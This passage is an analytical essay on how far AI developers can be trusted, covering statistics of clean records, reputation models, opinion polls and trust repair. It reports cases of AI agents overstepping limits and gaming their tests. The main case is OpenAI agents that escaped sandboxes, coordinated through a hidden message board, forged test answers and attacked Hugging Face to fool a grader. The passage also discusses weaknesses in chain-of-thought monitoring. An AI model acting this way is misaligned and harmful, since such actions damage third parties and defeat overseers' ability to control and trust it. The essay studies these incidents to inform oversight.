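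The constraint would hold if the model stayed unreleased until the company had fixed the problem, and if the committee members who refused the release still had their seats a year later. It would fail if executives released the model under another name, changed the committee's powers or replaced its members. If the company persuaded the committee with new evidence, outsiders would need to see that evidence before deciding whether the constraint had held. If employees threatened to leave, as they did in 2023, the outcome might depend on whether another company could offer them the same technology to work on.

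## How much a good record proves, and how trust can be measured

Developers have released many models without a catastrophe and kept many promises that were easy to keep, but their boards and charters have faced few hard tests. Whatever people think would justify relying on developers, they need some way to learn from such a record. Even supporters of a halt would have to decide how much a series of clean inspections proved.

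### What a record without failures can rule out

Suppose a model behaves dangerously in an unknown fraction p of its tasks, and testers watch it complete n tasks without a failure. If the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so statisticians usually take 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which they call the rule of three. After 300 clean tasks, the bound is about 1%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level, testers need about 30,000 clean tasks.

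In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule of three to doctors, who might otherwise read a complication rate of zero as proof of safety. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death still cannot rule out a death rate of 5%.

A developer can run 30,000 automated tests fairly cheaply, but it releases only a few frontier models a year. After 30 releases without a catastrophe, the rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a catastrophe at about 10% per release, which is far too high to be reassuring.

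The upper bound on the failure rate is not an estimate of the risk, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use it to be cautious may make worse decisions. The alternative is to start with a range of beliefs about the failure rate and update it, but the result depends on the starting beliefs. After 300 clean trials, one common "neutral" starting point gives an average failure rate of 0.33%, and another gives 0.17%. The paper recommends using everything people know, such as how similar systems have behaved, instead of pretending to know nothing.

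The rule also assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but each new AI model may have a different one. Thirty safe releases are weak evidence about the next model's safety if it is the first that could cause a catastrophe. Aviation engineers face a milder version of this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software that should fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

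Engineers can't count on saving time by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating from the improvement, because every repair creates a new program. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Observations are often not independent either. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* pooled three trials in which many children received fluoride varnish several times and none had a harmful reaction. A child who tolerates one treatment will probably tolerate the next, so repeated treatments are weaker evidence than treatments of different children. With no reactions to study, the researchers could not measure how strong this effect was, so they calculated the upper bound on the risk for several possible strengths.

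The same adjustment matters for AI tests. Suppose testers run 30 scenarios ten times each and see no failures. If the runs are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the bound rises to about 5.5%. If a model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 300 runs count as only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 10%.

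Finally, people may not notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a developer's monitoring catches only one failure in five, 300 apparently clean tasks support an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate, rather than 1%. Even that bound would be too low if the model behaved better when it detected a test.

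### Cheap promises and costly ones

Promises need a different calculation, because a company chooses whether to keep them. Suppose outsiders think a developer is equally likely to be reliable or opportunistic. A reliable developer keeps a promise that is easy to keep with probability 0.98. An opportunistic one keeps it with probability 0.95, because it would gain little by breaking it. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, each kept promise multiplies the odds that the developer is reliable by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. Twenty kept promises raise the odds from 1 to only 1.86, a probability of about 65%.

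Suppose keeping a promise requires a large sacrifice, so that a reliable developer keeps it with probability 0.9 and an opportunistic one with probability 0.2. Keeping it multiplies the odds that the developer is reliable by 4.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 82%. Keeping about 48 promises that require little sacrifice would provide the same evidence.

Outsiders mostly want to know whether the developer will keep its next costly promise, which even a reliable developer sometimes fails to do.

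| Record so far | Chance that the developer is reliable | Chance that it keeps the next costly promise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 55% |
| Twenty cheap promises kept | 65% | 66% |
| One costly promise kept | 82% | 77% |
| Twenty cheap promises and one costly promise kept | 89% | 83% |
| Twenty cheap promises kept, one costly promise broken | 19% | 33% |

A company that breaks one promise that was hard to keep loses far more trust than it gained by keeping twenty easy ones. The twenty may also count for less than they do in the table. If they were all promises to publish reports, and the same public relations department made sure the company kept them, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

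The probabilities are invented, but they help show where people disagree. Anthropic lost a contract when it refused to drop its restrictions on military use. Someone who thinks only a principled company would have done this might keep the probability that an opportunist would refuse at 0.2. Someone who thinks the refusal also attracted customers and recruits might raise it to 0.6, in which case the refusal would increase the chance that Anthropic is reliable only from 50% to 60%. Even if the two agreed on everything Anthropic did, they couldn't settle the argument without knowing what it expected to gain or lose when it decided.

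### Why an opportunist may behave well for years

An opportunist's probability of keeping a promise can change, because a company that knows others are watching may behave well to look reliable. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, analysed this using the example of a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of many towns, one after another. If a competitor enters, the store can share the market or start a price war that costs both of them money.

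An ordinary store would rather share the market than fight a price war. In the last town it has no later competitors to deter, so it would share, and the competitor knows this and enters. A price war in the second-last town would therefore deter nobody, so the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so the store never fights and never gains a reputation for fighting.

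Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption by supposing that competitors see a small chance that this store likes price wars. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early on, since sharing a market even once would reveal that it doesn't like them. Suppose the chance is 10%, and a competitor gains as much from entering unopposed as it loses in a price war. Competitors then stay away until only three towns are left. Even a chance of one in a thousand keeps them away while more than ten towns remain.

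If we replace the store that likes price wars with a developer that always keeps its word, the model describes an opportunistic developer that imitates a reliable one. During the long early period both would act the same way, so outsiders would learn nothing from watching them. The useful evidence comes near the end, when imitation stops being worthwhile. In the example, a store that fights in the third-last town raises competitors' estimate of the chance that it likes price wars from 10% to 25%. If another competitor challenges it in the next town and it fights again, the estimate rises to 50%.

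Every town in the main model is worth the same, so the ordinary store gives in because it has little future left, not because any one decision is unusually important. But Kreps and Wilson also found that a store gives in at the first challenge if it cares too little about the future. Their condition is the reputation inequality from the discussion of promises, so a very large immediate gain would have the same effect. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied when someone benefits from exploiting a reputation for reliability. An opportunist is most tempted to do so when the current decision matters much more than later ones.

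A developer close to automating its own research could face both conditions at once, so its past good conduct would be weak evidence of what it would do next.

A company can also be honest without following a fixed rule. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) models a player who learns about its circumstances, announces what it will do and then acts. The honest type always does what it announced. A reputation for this can be valuable when other people don't know which actions are possible at the time, and outsiders often don't know which actions are possible for an AI developer. A developer could openly weaken its policy every year and still be honest in this sense. Its record would be good evidence that it will do what it announces next, but not that what it announces will be safe.

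### How imperfect monitoring wears reputations down

Kreps and Wilson assumed that everyone sees what the store does, but outsiders see much less of a developer's conduct. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) studied a model in which a long-lived player deals with a series of short-lived ones, who see only unreliable signs of what it has done. They showed that an opportunist can build a reputation for behaviour against its interests, but can't keep it for ever when the signs are unreliable.

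Suppose that in any month outsiders see a worrying sign with probability 0.1 if a developer is keeping its promises and 0.2 if it is breaking them. If they think the developer is 50% likely to be reliable, one worrying sign lowers that to 33%. If they start at 99%, the same sign lowers it only to 98%. An opportunistic developer with an excellent reputation can therefore break a promise with almost no damage to that reputation. The same is true the next month, so it keeps breaking promises, and the worrying signs slowly add up. Cripps and colleagues proved that outsiders eventually learn the truth. If monitoring were perfect, a single breach would expose the opportunist, so it could have a lasting reason to keep its promises.

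A developer's reputation may fall too slowly to warn outsiders in time. In this example, if a developer cut corners every month, its reputation would typically take almost nine years to fall from 99% to 50%. If better monitoring raised the probability of a worrying sign when the developer cut corners from 0.2 to 0.8, the fall would take less than four months. This is a strong argument for outside evaluators, because a reputation means little if outsiders would need most of a decade to notice that the developer no longer deserved it.

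The model also assumes that the developer's character never changes. But companies replace their leaders, and three of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman left OpenAI's board within days. Suppose outsiders think a developer has an 82% chance of being reliable, and then a new chief executive takes over. If they see a 30% chance that the change is big enough to return them to even odds, their estimate falls to 72%. They should lower it more if the new leader can rewrite the company's rules alone, and less if a charter or a regulator limits what any leader can do.

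One advantage of turnover is that it keeps outsiders unsure whom they are dealing with. Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations can last if some of this doubt remains. Outsiders who know that a company might have changed will take new evidence more seriously, which gives its leaders a reason to keep behaving well.

### Who writes the record

All these calculations assume that the record is accurate, but developers write much of it themselves. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a player who can easily erase past actions. Honest players never erase anything. An opportunist that expects to be around for a very long time gains almost nothing in the end from trying to build a reputation, so reputation no longer encourages it to behave well.

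A developer can usually get a similar effect without deleting anything, by leaving an objection out of the minutes or deciding not to run a test.

Incident reports are especially hard to interpret. Suppose one developer has 100 serious incidents in a year and reports 80, while another has 400 and reports 40. A reader who counts reports would think the second developer is twice as safe, though it had four times as many incidents. Medicine has the same problem. Hospital reporting systems catch only a small share of mistakes, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators tell drug companies not to use voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is.

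A rise in reports could mean that a developer has become more dangerous, more honest or busier. To separate these explanations, outsiders would need to know how much its AI is used and what share of incidents it catches and reports. A measure of use, such as the hours that AI agents worked, would turn the count of reports into a rate. An evaluator could estimate the share reported by secretly staging 50 harmless test incidents. If the developer reported 40 of them, it probably reports about 80% of similar real ones, though staged incidents may be easier to notice. Until outsiders have such figures, it would be a mistake to punish a company just for reporting more than its rivals, since this would encourage all of them to report less.

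Scorecards have a different weakness in that companies learn what earns points. English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, describes how reported times improved greatly, but inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" some times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also differed widely in which calls they counted as life-threatening. Some of the improvement was probably real, but the target had become a poor measure of it.

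An AI developer could likewise raise its score on an index that rewards published policies by publishing more of them. This would improve transparency but might not make any model safer. An index that weights every indicator equally also hides the difference between promises that are easy to keep and those that are hard to keep. Graders could give most weight to actions that an opportunist would avoid. They could also choose some checks at random after the year has ended, so that companies could not prepare for them.

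### What the polls found

None of this evidence measures how far the public trusts developers, which pollsters have studied in detail. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys about AI and found more negative than positive views in every one. Roser included only surveys that choose people at random, mostly by writing to random addresses or calling random telephone numbers. Many other polls use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, and their results can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

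Survey results still depend on how the question is worded. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 52% of people chose the option that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. When Quinnipiac University asked a similar question, far more people chose a side. The broadest international study, by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG, asked people how willing they were to trust AI systems.

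| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Does the growing use of AI make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May 2026 | 3,270 US adults | Does AI do more harm or more good? | 39% more harm, 9% more good |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 1,397 US adults, by telephone | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 55% more harm, 34% more good |
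| Ipsos, October 2026 | 2,545 US adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |
| Melbourne and KPMG, November 2024 to January 2025 | More than 48,000 people in 47 countries | How willing are you to trust AI systems? | 46% willing |

Americans have become more negative about AI. In 2021, people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one. By 2026, the ratio was more than five to one. In October, 64% told the polling centre AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) found a similar increase in worry about the pace of AI among 5,273 adults whom Pew surveyed the same month.

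One poll seems to point the other way. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that the share of Americans who viewed AI favourably rose from 42% to 46% in the month to early October, while the share who viewed it unfavourably fell from 51% to 45%. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, a four-point rise in favourable views could easily be due to chance. People can also like AI as a product and still think it is developing too fast.

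Fewer surveys cover the companies. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. That question covers every business that uses AI, including banks and shops. Pew asked about developing AI as well as using it, in a study published in April 2025. It found that 59% of US adults and 55% of the AI experts it surveyed had little or no confidence in American companies to do so responsibly, which suggests that ignorance of the technology does not explain most of the public's doubt.

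### Where the 15% figure comes from

In a survey that Anthropic (2026) published in June, 15% of respondents said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025. People often repeat the result as "only about 15% of Americans trust AI companies". *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers* (Trent, 2026), for example, gives the figure without a source.

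This is narrower than trusting the companies in general, so the low figure may partly reflect doubts about their legitimacy rather than their competence or honesty. Anthropic also counted people who skipped the question or answered "don't know" among the other 85%, so the result doesn't show that 85% distrust the companies.

AI companies scored lowest of all the institutions in the survey, but governments did little better. The federal government and international bodies each scored 20% and state and local governments 19%, compared with 43% for independent experts. Yet 71% of respondents wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Many people apparently want public oversight from institutions they don't much trust, perhaps because they trust the companies even less or because they can vote a government out.

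The survey's huge sample makes it look more precise than it is. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, but that covers only chance variation. YouGov recruits its panel from volunteers, so Roser's rule would exclude the survey. YouGov used quotas and weights to match the population's age, sex, education and ethnicity, but people who join online panels may still differ from others in how they feel about technology. A larger sample does not reduce this error. Anthropic also has an interest in the subject, and the announcement mentions the company's own proposals for regulation, though a company trying to flatter its industry would be unlikely to publicize this result. By the end of November 2026, the data were also a year old.

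Other wordings give very different numbers. In a February 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that 35% of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount, more than twice the figure for trust in AI companies' decisions. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) measures whether people trust each AI brand "to do the right thing", which could mean anything from giving accurate answers to refusing a military contract. To tell whether trust is rising, it is better to compare answers to the same question over time than to compare these figures with each other.

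### What polls cannot show

Even a perfect poll would measure trust rather than trustworthiness. For *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (November 2026), YouGov asked Americans about the heads of major AI companies. Few respondents could have seen a safety test, a redacted report or board minutes. Their answers may be sensible reactions to the news, but they add no independent evidence about what these leaders will do.

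Most polls also don't separate careful developers from careless ones. Trent argues that people treat AI as a single category, so one company's failure lowers trust in all AI companies. If that is right, a developer could behave much better than its rivals without any poll showing it. A careless developer could also benefit from its rivals' good conduct, much as the worst polluters in the chemical industry benefited from the reputation of Responsible Care.

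Use is not a reliable sign of trust either. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 66% of people used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. An employee may use a chatbot because the boss expects it, and a student because everyone else does. Anthropic found that people who used AI every day, both at work and at home, trusted AI companies more than other people did. Experience may have reassured them, or trusting people may have been more willing to start using it. Even so, 74% of these heavy users wanted the government involved, slightly more than in the public as a whole.

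To find out whether trust is well placed, researchers would have to compare what people expect of a company with what it then does. They could ask a random sample of the public and a group of experts how likely each developer is to keep particular promises, such as publishing a safety report before its next release. A year later, they could check which promises each developer had kept. If a company kept six of ten, people who had given each promise a 90% chance trusted it too much, and those who had said 30% trusted it too little.

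Forecasters already score such predictions by squaring the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which is 1 for a kept promise and 0 for a broken one. Lower scores are better. If developers kept six out of ten promises, someone who said 90% every time would average 0.33, and someone who said 60% would average 0.24. A falling score would show people were getting better at judging developers, whether their trust had risen or fallen. The method needs promises precise enough to check, and it would provide little evidence about a catastrophe that nobody has yet seen.

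## How trust is regained after a failure

Trust repair is what a person or company does to become reliable again, and to be seen as reliable, after a failure. Most experiments on trust repair measure only whether people trust again, and a good apology may restore trust without removing the cause of the failure.

### Apologies, denials and lies

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed 200 students a video of a job interview. The interviewer told the applicant, a tax accountant, that people at her last firm had accused her of filing a return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules, a failure of competence. Others heard that she had done it on purpose, a failure of integrity. She then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

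The apology generally worked better when the accusation was incompetence, and the denial worked better when it was dishonesty. In Kim and colleagues' explanation, people expect even able people to do badly sometimes, so they infer little about someone's ability from one mistake. But they think an honest person would never cheat, so they take one admitted act of cheating as proof of dishonesty. Neither response seems to have restored trust to its level before the accusation.

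In a second experiment, 444 students also learned whether an official investigation had found the applicant guilty. Guilty applicants generally did worse if they had denied the accusation, but when the accusation was deliberate cheating, denial made almost no difference on most measures. Fuoli et al. later found that denial also worked better than apology for a company accused of wrongdoing, even when the evidence of guilt was strong. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found that silence was no better for either kind of failure. A guilty company therefore has some reason to deny the accusation, and outsiders should give little weight to how convincing its first statement sounds.

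In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) studied what happens to trust when people can watch someone's conduct over time. In each of seven rounds, 262 participants received $6, which they could keep or pass to a partner. Passing it tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The experimenters secretly scripted the partner, who returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Before the first two rounds, half of the participants also got messages that falsely promised them $12.

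Participants whose partner had taken the money without lying mostly came to trust the partner again. Those whose partner had also lied were still 36 percentage points less likely to pass the money in the sixth round, and the researchers projected from a statistical model that the gap would last. Before the third round, some partners promised to return $9 from then on. This raised the share who passed the money by 58 points among participants whose partner had not lied, but by only about 7 points among those whose partner had. By the sixth round, partners who behaved well without making a promise had regained almost as much trust as those who also made one. A short apology that offered no compensation made no significant difference.

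The participants were students playing an anonymous partner for a few dollars. Even when they kept their money, they learned what the partner would have returned, which Schweitzer and colleagues say makes trust easier to regain. People outside an AI developer rarely get such clear evidence, and a developer, unlike the partner, can replace the people responsible. Of the study's results, the one about deception probably applies best to companies, because a lie is a good reason to discount the next promise, even if someone else makes it.

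### Four stages of recovery

*Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation*, by Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey, follows a British utility after a scandal over fraud and manipulated data. Gillespie and Dietz had earlier divided an organisation's recovery into four stages. Its leaders first acknowledge the failure, express regret, promise an investigation and stop anything obviously still dangerous. They then diagnose what went wrong, including the pressures and weak controls behind the immediate mistake. They may blame the wrong cause if they rush, but they look evasive if they take too long. The organisation then makes reforms, apologising and paying compensation if it was at fault. Finally, it evaluates whether the reforms worked.

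Gillespie and Dietz wrote about employees' trust, and they thought an organisation could regain it without the final stage, evaluation. People at risk from an AI developer need an evaluation more, because they do not work there and cannot see the reforms for themselves. Gillespie and Dietz also expected that, after a failure of integrity, constraints would be more convincing than displays of good character, which a dishonest organisation can also put on.

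### The attack on Hugging Face

In May 2026 OpenAI began training several research models in sandboxes, virtual computers that should keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models could install software through a shared server. They found they could also use the server to reach the internet and to leave files for one another, which turned it into a message board. By 4 July their activity had crashed the server.

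OpenAI's security team removed some exposed passwords, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume. Another team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board. OpenAI admits that it should have acted sooner on these early signals.

On 8 July agents rebuilt the message board while taking a test of their ability to break into software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents learned within hours to forge the answers. But they wrongly believed that the automatic grader would check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to fool the grader. About 1,200 agents sent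 more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew who was responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible.

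| Stage | OpenAI's actions | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate response | It admitted responsibility on 21 July, a day after linking the attack to its agents | The admission and its date, and the attack itself, which Hugging Face documented separately |
| Diagnosis | It published a 37-page report and let outside researchers study the attack | How the agents behaved from 7 to 13 July, from records that OpenAI supplied |
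| Reform | It announced stricter isolation, more monitoring and a rule for pausing dangerous activity | That it made these commitments, but mostly not whether it keeps them |
| Evaluation | It began publishing other incidents and let in outside assessors | The incidents it published, and whatever the assessors' terms let them report |

OpenAI's immediate response was good once it knew what had happened. OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report and assigned its Safety and Security Committee to oversee the review. It published the report five weeks later.

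The outside diagnosis was valuable but narrow. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI chose the dates they could study and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and its planned remedies. It could also redact almost any non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the exceptions they noted.

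They also admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this worry affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

The investigation changed what the public knew about the scale of the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had previously thought only one or two agents were involved. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack, but also describes agents trying to satisfy the grader. The motive matters for the remedy because blocking access to the solutions would not stop agents that already have an answer from disguising how they got it.

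### Where outsiders must take OpenAI's word

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning (chain of thought) whenever they use tools in training or tests. A serious alert pages staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In August OpenAI said that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, was still on hold. The hold was a sacrifice if OpenAI kept to it, but OpenAI decides for itself when to restart.

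OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar kind. Fortune (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's tests, the chain of thought of its newer Astra model revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour. The company is therefore relying more on a safeguard that may be getting weaker. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

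An outside evaluator could check the 30-minute rule fairly easily by setting off harmless alerts at random times and recording how long staff took to respond. METR's October review of OpenAI's monitoring found weaknesses, but it examined the system as it stood on 21 July, so it can't show whether the August reforms worked. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits its promise of stricter standards, but its dismissal of three safety researchers may have made staff less willing to help outside evaluators.

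### Incidents that came out late

OpenAI had known for weeks about another incident, in which its agents took over a German coding wiki and made more than 15,000 edits, but it said nothing until researchers published the evidence. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Fortune (2026) then reported that the agents had reached a dozen more websites and exposed one user's access key in a public log at Vanderbilt University.

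OpenAI published six more cases in mid-September, the first under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 16 October the total was 19, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI called two of the latest cases "critical" but had not found or disclosed them until months after they happened.

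Australia's government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If OpenAI told Australia as soon as it found the breach, the delay was mainly a failure of monitoring. Trust will be much harder to regain if the company knew earlier and kept quiet, because that would be a failure of honesty. OpenAI could help outsiders tell which happened by publishing when each incident occurred, when staff first noticed it and when the company told the victim.

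OpenAI still deserves credit for these disclosures, since much of the world would otherwise not know about the incidents. But Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that existing American transparency laws would not cover such events. OpenAI can therefore narrow its disclosure policy whenever it becomes too embarrassing to disclose them.

Anthropic disclosed three less severe cases in which its own models hacked outside companies during tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a contractor, Irregular, which had mistakenly given the models internet access. That mistake explains how the models got online, but not why they attacked other companies' systems. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies later acknowledged their incidents had gone further than they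 first said.

### Nuclear plants, corporate monitors and robotaxis

Other industries have longer records of recovery. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The grades are not public, but the utilities' chief executives hear one another's, and their shared insurer considers them when it sets premiums.

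Peer pressure alone was not enough. INPO, the American nuclear industry's own oversight body, criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years, but the decisive step came in 1987, when the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board blaming the management, and the top executives soon left. American reactors produced about 56% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, though regulation and ownership also changed, and output is an imperfect measure of safety.

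The owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island also had to win back permission to run it. The reactor stayed shut for more than six years while the regulator held hearings on its managers, the training of its operators and its equipment. The owner regained the regulator's confidence, and the reactor restarted in October 1985 and ran until 2019. But the owner did not regain the consent of its neighbours. Voters in three nearby counties had opposed the restart by about two to one in a non-binding vote in 1982.

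Prosecutors and courts sometimes make a company accept an independent monitor, who checks for several years whether it is carrying out promised reforms. The German engineering company Siemens paid about $1.6 billion in 2008 to settle bribery cases in the United States and Germany. Its chairman and chief executive had already left, and a former German finance minister, Theo Waigel, monitored it for the next four years. Siemens completed the term and kept its eligibility for American government contracts, which it would have risked losing if it had cheated again.

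A monitor achieved much less at the Californian utility PG&E, which began five years of criminal probation in 2017 after one of its gas pipelines exploded and killed eight people. During that time its equipment started a wildfire, for which the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. The supervising judge, William Alsup, said in 2022 that PG&E would leave probation as "a continuing menace to California". One likely reason is that nobody could threaten to close a company that supplies millions of people with power. Governments could have the same problem with an AI developer if hospitals and public agencies came to depend on its models.

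General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, failed to recover. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's regulator said Cruise had not shown it the video of the dragging, and suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection but had not mentioned the dragging.

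Cruise then did much of what Gillespie and Dietz recommend. It took its driverless cars off the road, published the law firm's critical report and replaced its leaders. In 2024 it also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false crash report. It never regained its driverless permits in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December, citing cost and competition. The concealment was not the only cause of Cruise's end, but it turned a crash that another driver had started into a dispute about whether regulators could believe the company.

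### A credible way back

Full disclosure has to come first, because people have little reason to believe a company's promises after a deception. The company should tell victims and regulators what happened before reporters do, including the facts that make it look worst. Outsiders should then investigate the cause, and the company should not choose which events they may examine. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. OpenAI left the remedies out of the August investigation.

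The company should lose some permissions while it is being investigated, as the owner of Three Mile Island did. A developer whose agents had escaped might continue to sell its existing products but lose permission to test more capable agents without full safeguards. This would protect outsiders and give the company a financial reason to cooperate.

Someone other than the company should publish the conditions for restoring those permissions before the company tries to meet them. For instance, a regulator could require staff to respond correctly to 59 staged alerts in a row. Staff with a true success rate below 95% would have less than a 5% chance of passing.

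Checking has to last long enough to show a real improvement. Suppose a developer's agents used to cause one serious incident a month. By the rule of three, three months without an incident would show with 95% confidence only that the rate had not risen. Showing that it had fallen to a tenth of its old level would take 30 months without an incident, or 60 if monitoring caught only half of the incidents. Tests could supply some evidence sooner, but part of the monitoring would have to be repeated for each more capable model.

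An industry that replaces its models every few months would find five years of checking hard to accept. A regulator could shorten the wait by restoring permissions one at a time, starting with those where another failure would do the least damage.

### Whether some failures should be final

All of this assumes that a company deserves another chance. If a second failure could kill millions of people, nobody should wait 30 months to find out whether one will happen. A company that expects to regain trust also has less reason to prevent the first failure.

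A company that would lose everything by reporting a failure has a strong reason to hide it, and may hide the first warning of a larger danger with it. A permanent penalty can also turn out to be a mistake. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up auditing public companies after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, when almost nothing was left of the firm. Closing one AI developer might achieve little if its researchers took the same methods to a rival. If no developer can reliably contain its agents, the failure is a reason to restrict all of them.

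Regulators can revoke a particular permission, or bar an executive from the industry, without closing the company. Revoking all of a company's permissions makes most sense if it deliberately deceives the authorities about a catastrophic danger, because its reports are then weak evidence, or if it repeats a serious failure while it is supposed to be proving that it has reformed. The published evidence about the Hugging Face attack points mainly to incompetence, which justifies restrictions on OpenAI rather than a permanent ban. Proof that OpenAI had knowingly concealed a dangerous incident from a government would make the case for a ban much stronger.
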